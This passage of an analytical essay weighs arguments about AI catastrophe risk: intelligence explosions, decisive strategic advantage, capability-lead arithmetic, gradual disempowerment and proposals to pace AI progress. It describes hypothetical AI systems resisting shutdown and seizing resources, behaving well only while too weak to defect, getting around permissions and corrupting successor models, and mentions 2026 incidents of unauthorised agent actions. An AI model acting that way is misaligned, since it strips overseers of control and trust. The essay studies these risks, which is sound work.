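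2. The systems come to exceed human ability in the domains that matter for control, such as hacking, persuasion, strategy and research.
3. Their goals are not reliably the ones their developers intended.
4. Nobody corrects this in time.

A capability curve supports at most the first two premises. Even the first also requires a curve for the speed of testing. Suppose testers need six months to find and fix the serious faults in a new model. They can keep up if the company releases one model a year, but if it releases one every two months, the fourth model comes out as they finish with the first. The second premise depends on which abilities are improving, because a steep curve for mathematics and programming doesn't show that AI is also getting better at persuasion.

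The third premise is about a system's goals, which no capability score measures. Two systems with identical scores could have very different goals. The fourth is about whether people notice a problem and are able and willing to stop, and the growth curve affects only how much time they have to do so.

People who agree about the curve can therefore disagree about the danger. Suppose two researchers are certain of the first two premises. One sees a 30% chance that the systems' goals go wrong and, if they do, a 50% chance that nobody corrects them in time, which makes the risk 15%. The other puts both chances at 90%, which makes the risk 81%.

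### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a fast enough takeoff would probably give one system a decisive strategic advantage, so that nobody could stop it from doing what it wanted. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) reconstructs his wider argument in four steps: somebody builds a superintelligence within decades or centuries, it gains a decisive strategic advantage, it captures most of the resources within reach, including those in space, and it uses them in ways that conflict with human values.

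Bostrom supported the last step with two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system with almost any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that most final goals give a system the same reasons to protect itself, acquire resources and become more intelligent. In a deliberately silly example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips takes over the world's resources and stops people from switching it off, because otherwise there would be fewer paperclips.

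Benthall thinks Bostrom also assumed, without saying so, that exponentially growing intelligence leads to a decisive strategic advantage. Exponential growth isn't enough for that. METR's time horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, and no company has gained control of the world. If two companies' systems improve at the same constant percentage rate, with one a few months behind, the ratio of their capabilities never changes.

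*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* mainly objects that Bostrom used "intelligence" in three senses. The first is a single quantity that can increase itself, which runaway growth requires. The second is the whole range of human abilities, which a system would need to become good at things as different as hacking and social manipulation. But a system with that range could also reflect on its own goals, so Bostrom needed a third, narrower sense, skill at planning and prediction, to explain why it would never question an absurd goal.

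A commenter replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once, and that people with a deep understanding of literature and moral philosophy have still had terrible aims. The second point looks stronger now than it did in 2018, because language models can discuss moral dilemmas fluently, but this doesn't guarantee that they will act on what they say.

Garfinkel raised a different objection in an interview by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He said that even if most possible goals are harmful, developers won't necessarily build a system that has one, because the number of bad designs matters less than how well the design process avoids them. For example, most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open, yet engineers build planes with all of them closed.

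### One attempt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, think training is a very poor way to prevent bad goals. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves as its developers want on the training tasks, but nobody can tell from those numbers what the system is trying to achieve. They compare training to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants. People ended up wanting sweet food and sex, and once they had the technology, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. An AI that behaved well in training could likewise pursue something very different from what its developers wanted once it had more options.

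Yudkowsky and Soares also defend the fourth premise with an argument that depends little on speed. Developers can safely test their methods only on systems too weak to overpower humanity. They must then rely on those methods for the first system that is strong enough, and if the methods fail, nobody can try again. Slower progress would leave more time to prepare, but developers would still have to take that step. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die, and they call for an international halt.

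Their certainty goes well beyond the evidence from evolution. Evolution could select people only through survival and reproduction, while AI developers can choose the training tasks, look for unwanted behaviour and train again. The argument about a single attempt is harder to answer. If ability rises in small steps, the last safe system will closely resemble the first dangerous one, so developers should be able to learn about the dangerous system by testing the safe one. But those tests would mislead them if the safe system behaved well only because it was still too weak to get away with behaving badly.

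The incidents of 2026 in which AI agents acted without authorisation support the third premise, because they show that training doesn't reliably produce the behaviour developers intend. They are not evidence about the shape of the capability curve.

### How speed widens a lead

Faster progress widens the capability gap that a given lead in time produces. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists this among the dangers of self-improving AI, because a wider gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. If both follow the same exponential curve, the leader's capability is 2^(L/D) times the rival's, where L is the lead in time and D is the doubling time. The table applies this formula to a four-month lead.

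| Doubling time | Leader's capability, compared with the rival's | Lead that would give a ratio of only 1.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times | 4 months |
| 4 months | 2 times | 6 weeks |
| 2 months | 4 times | 20 days |
| 1 month | 16 times | 10 days |

A four-month gap between the best closed models and open models, which anyone can download, is realistic. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models are that far behind.

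AI Impacts suggests that one party could gain a decisive strategic advantage only through a large discontinuity. The table shows a possible exception. If growth speeds up smoothly from one doubling a year to one a month, and a rival stays four months behind the leader, the ratio of the leader's level to the rival's rises from 1.26 to 16.

A ratio of 16 doesn't show how much more power the leader would have. If capability means software efficiency, the leader can run 16 times as many copies of an AI on the same chips, and a rival with 16 times as many chips could run just as many. The leader could instead use the efficiency to train a better model. By the conversion Cunningham and colleagues use, a 16-fold gain is worth about 18 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. A country with Astra whose rivals had only GPT-5 would have a real advantage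 in programming and mathematics, but that alone wouldn't let it dictate terms to a nuclear power.

The value of a lead also depends on the contest. A chess player 16 times as strong as the opponent, measured by odds, takes 94% of the points, but both players start with the same pieces. Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner can lose an unbalanced game. A grandmaster who starts without a queen or rooks will usually lose to a good club player. Territory, factories, armies and allies are also unevenly distributed, and a capability curve doesn't measure them. In computer security, however, even a small lead might be enough, because an attacker needs only one hole that the defender has missed.

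The rival's four-month lag might also change. Theft, published research and employees who change jobs can shorten it, and the leader can lengthen it by keeping its best models for its own research.

### Three dangers

Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to bring great benefits sooner, including medical cures, but describe three ways it would increase the risks.

First, AI would improve faster than society can adapt. Biological attacks, cyberattacks and job losses would arrive sooner, leaving governments less time to agree to slow down or give up certain technologies. In computer security, AI can speed up both attack and defence, so defences could keep pace, though organisations may be slow to install them. Biology is more worrying because, even if AI speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute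 it and give it to each recipient. The order of advances matters too, since a model that can help design a pathogen might arrive before adequate safeguards against its misuse.

Second, human oversight would weaken. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. AI could help to supervise AI, but nobody knows how to make such supervision reliable, and Chan and colleagues report that recent systems have become harder to oversee. A system with the wrong goals could also corrupt the successors it helps to build, and Ord points out that this could spoil every later system. Testers who examined only the newest model might then miss the cause of a fault.

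Third, checks on power would erode. Courts, legislatures, rival companies and rival states can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. People with secret access to the best systems could use them to manipulate key officials. In the longer run, a government that had automated its main functions would need the cooperation of fewer people to seize or keep power.

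The third danger can arise even if AI is obedient, because a docile machine obeys whoever controls it. If a small group used an obedient superintelligence to take over a country, everyone else would lose control even though the machine had met Good's condition. The third premise would then be true, in effect, for everyone except the group's leaders.

Chan and colleagues consider all three dangers uncertain. AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at most things, which would give society more time. Even AI that surpassed people at everything might not speed up technology much if experiments, supply chains and regulation remained slow. AI could also speed up safety research, and other companies could catch up quickly enough to preserve the checks on power.

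### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that rapid progress in the laboratory leads to rapid change outside it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing useful products and from getting those products adopted. Adoption depends on how quickly people, organisations and laws change, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working practices to benefit from it.

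Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. They argue that people decide how much power to give AI and can limit it with audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic shut-offs. If they are right, the second premise can be true without much danger, and the time adoption takes helps people prevent the fourth from coming true.

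The economic evidence so far mostly supports them. On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith observes that most people use AI every day but still live and work much as they did before. Productivity has grown fairly well, but not spectacularly, and AI hasn't significantly disrupted employment.

But AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as it exists, without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic. The first two dangers could therefore begin inside a company, before the model has any customers. Restricted permissions also help only if the AI can't get around them, and the third premise gives a reason to worry that it might try. So slow adoption is a good objection to predictions of sudden economic change, but a weaker one to the fear that a developer might lose control of its own systems.

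Adoption can also speed up abruptly. In a November 2026 Noahpinion post, Smith argues that a technology usually spreads once it is useful enough to be worth buying, and that its local effect on productivity is then rapid and soon over. He cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines. A steady rise in AI ability could produce many such bursts as AI becomes worth buying in one industry after another.

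### The brain in a box

Garfinkel's main objection is that the classic arguments depend on a sudden jump. His talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018) describes the usual story, in which a single system quickly becomes far more capable than any other, researchers give it a simple goal, and it pursues that goal by itself in ways they never intended. In machine learning, by contrast, Garfinkel pointed out that developers give feedback from the beginning and shape the system's behaviour as it becomes capable. He also doubted that human preferences would be especially hard to teach, since people had trained machines to recognise faces and fly helicopters without being able to define either skill precisely.

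In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel called the usual story the "brain in a box", a phrase he took from Yudkowsky. In this story, AI changes little for years, and then, within a day or a month, somebody has a machine with roughly the abilities of a human mind. Garfinkel thought it at least as plausible that AI would take over more tasks each year and that individual systems would gradually become more general. In that case, the first system able to do everything a person can do would already be far better than people at most of it and would exist alongside many other powerful systems.

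This affects the fourth premise. If AI improves gradually and people use it widely, they should see minor failures before catastrophic ones and can start building institutions to deal with such failures. Progress since 2020 has been much closer to Garfinkel's version than to the "brain in a box" scenario, so his objection weakens any argument in which the first serious failure comes as a complete surprise.

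People may not respond to the warnings that gradual progress gives them. Garfinkel used climate change as an example of a problem that people saw coming and still didn't handle adequately, though he thought they were much better off for having seen it. Progress may also become less gradual. Ord warns that if self-improvement makes each release a much larger advance than the last, society will lose the chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power.

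Garfinkel criticised the published arguments for worrying about AI, but he didn't claim to have shown that AI is safe. He said his objections weren't decisive, and he considered AI safety one of the best fields to work in. Not everyone who worried about AI relied on those arguments. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an online discussion of the interview, one commenter said he had already noticed many of the same flaws and was pessimistic about AI largely for other reasons.

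### Whether an explosion matters

Smith doubts that people should be debating an intelligence explosion. His first reason is that slowing down can't prevent one. If AI progress leads to an explosion once it reaches some threshold, halving its speed would only postpone the explosion, for example from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and Smith agrees with Vinge that competition makes a halt impossible. Once the explosion began, he adds, human research on AI safety would immediately fall behind, and the superintelligence would choose its own goals.

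Delay is more valuable than the argument implies. Suppose AI will reach the threshold in two years and safety researchers need three years to prepare for it. Halving the speed of progress would delay the threshold by only two years, but that would give them enough time. If human safety research becomes useless after the threshold, that is a reason to finish more of it beforehand.

Smith also assumes that nobody can intervene once the explosion has started. That may be true if each round of self-improvement takes seconds. But if no important round can take less than a month, as in the earlier example with a minimum generation time, people could still switch off the computers between rounds, provided they were watching and were willing to give up a lead.

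His second reason is more persuasive. Few people call AI's recent progress in mathematics, from simple sums to famous unsolved problems, an intelligence explosion. If progress continues at its present rate, Smith expects AI to surpass people in most domains within fairly few years. Ordinary exponential growth could then make the second premise true. The first premise would still depend on speed, since people can correct more mistakes in three years than in three months.

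### Dangers without a singularity

In Ord's example, a speed-up is dangerous even without runaway growth. Suppose human researchers would have produced the curve A(t), and AI makes the whole process ten times as fast, so the curve becomes A(10t). It keeps the same shape, with no new bend and no asymptote, but each year brings a decade of progress.

If progress became ten times faster, a four-month lead would be worth 40 months of progress at the old pace. If capability had been doubling every year, the leader would be about 10 times as capable as its rival, rather than 1.26 times. Laws would also fall behind. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. At ten times the speed, the technology would have made 33 years of progress at the old pace over that period.

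The danger comes from AI capabilities advancing faster than people can test them and respond. If capability research and safety testing both became ten times as fast, testers would be no further behind than they are now. Ord expects self-improvement to speed up AI capabilities more than it speeds up safety research, decisions within companies or society's ability to respond. That seems likely for courts and legislatures, but it is less clear for safety research, much of which, like capability research, consists of programming and experiments on AI models.

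Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even with slower progress than this, through many small, sensible decisions and without any AI system seizing power. Economies and governments serve human interests partly because they depend on people as workers, consumers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do the same work better and more cheaply, companies and governments will need people less and have weaker reasons to listen to them. Competition makes it hard to refuse to replace people, because a company that keeps its human staff may lose to one that doesn't.

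Governments that are funded by oil revenue show how this could happen. A ruler who doesn't need to tax a productive population has less reason to grant it political rights. Kulveit and colleagues worry that several such changes would reinforce one another. Companies that earned their profits with AI could lobby for laws that favour more automation, and AI-made news and entertainment could make those laws more popular.

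This argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion, a decisive strategic advantage or an AI that deceives its developers. Progress could take decades and follow an S-curve that levelled off slightly above human ability, provided AI was cheap. The argument also changes the third premise, because hardly anyone might want the overall result even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted.

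The weak point is the assumption that people would let it continue. Citizens who lose their value as workers could still vote to tax AI profits, spread ownership or reserve certain decisions for humans. Kulveit and colleagues fear that such powers will also erode as governments depend less on citizens. If so, people would have to use their influence while they still had it. Smith observes that AI hasn't yet disrupted employment, which suggests that workers still have most of that influence.

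### What proposals to pace AI assume

In 2026 many people proposed "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the rise in AI capability through government policy and AI companies' own decisions. Chan and colleagues recommend that policymakers consider limits on how fast capabilities may increase, and safety conditions for continuing development. They also suggest tools to check that companies comply and ways to pause particular research programs running in data centres. Ord lists monthly speed limits, compulsory pauses at certain levels of capability and bans on some methods of self-improvement.

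A speed limit on AI progress would require regulators to measure how much AI has improved. A limit of 1.25 ECI points a month would hold AI to its recent average pace on that index, but abilities the index doesn't cover could rise much faster. For a compulsory pause, regulators would only need to rank systems by ability, because the pause depends on when a system crosses a threshold. They would still need tests that work at the chosen level, and METR's time-horizon tasks became too easy for the best models within about a year.

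The proposals also assume that progress is slow enough for measurements to arrive in time. If capability doubles every month and an evaluation takes four months, the latest results describe a system one sixteenth as capable as the newest one. The regulators are then in the same position as the rival in the table above. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare their responses in advance and to consider placing independent auditors inside AI companies, much as inspectors work at American nuclear plants.

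Limits on new chips would slow progress only if progress depends on more chips. AI could repeatedly improve its own software using chips that a company already owns, so regulators would need to know how companies use their data centres. But Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse badly designed rules to slow every company except a favoured one. If only one company or country slows down, it gives up some of its lead, which may currently be only a few months.

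Finally, pacing helps only if safety research continues while capability growth slows. Work that mainly takes time, such as drafting laws or testing existing models, would benefit from every month of delay. But some faults may appear only in more capable systems, which researchers can't study until someone builds them.
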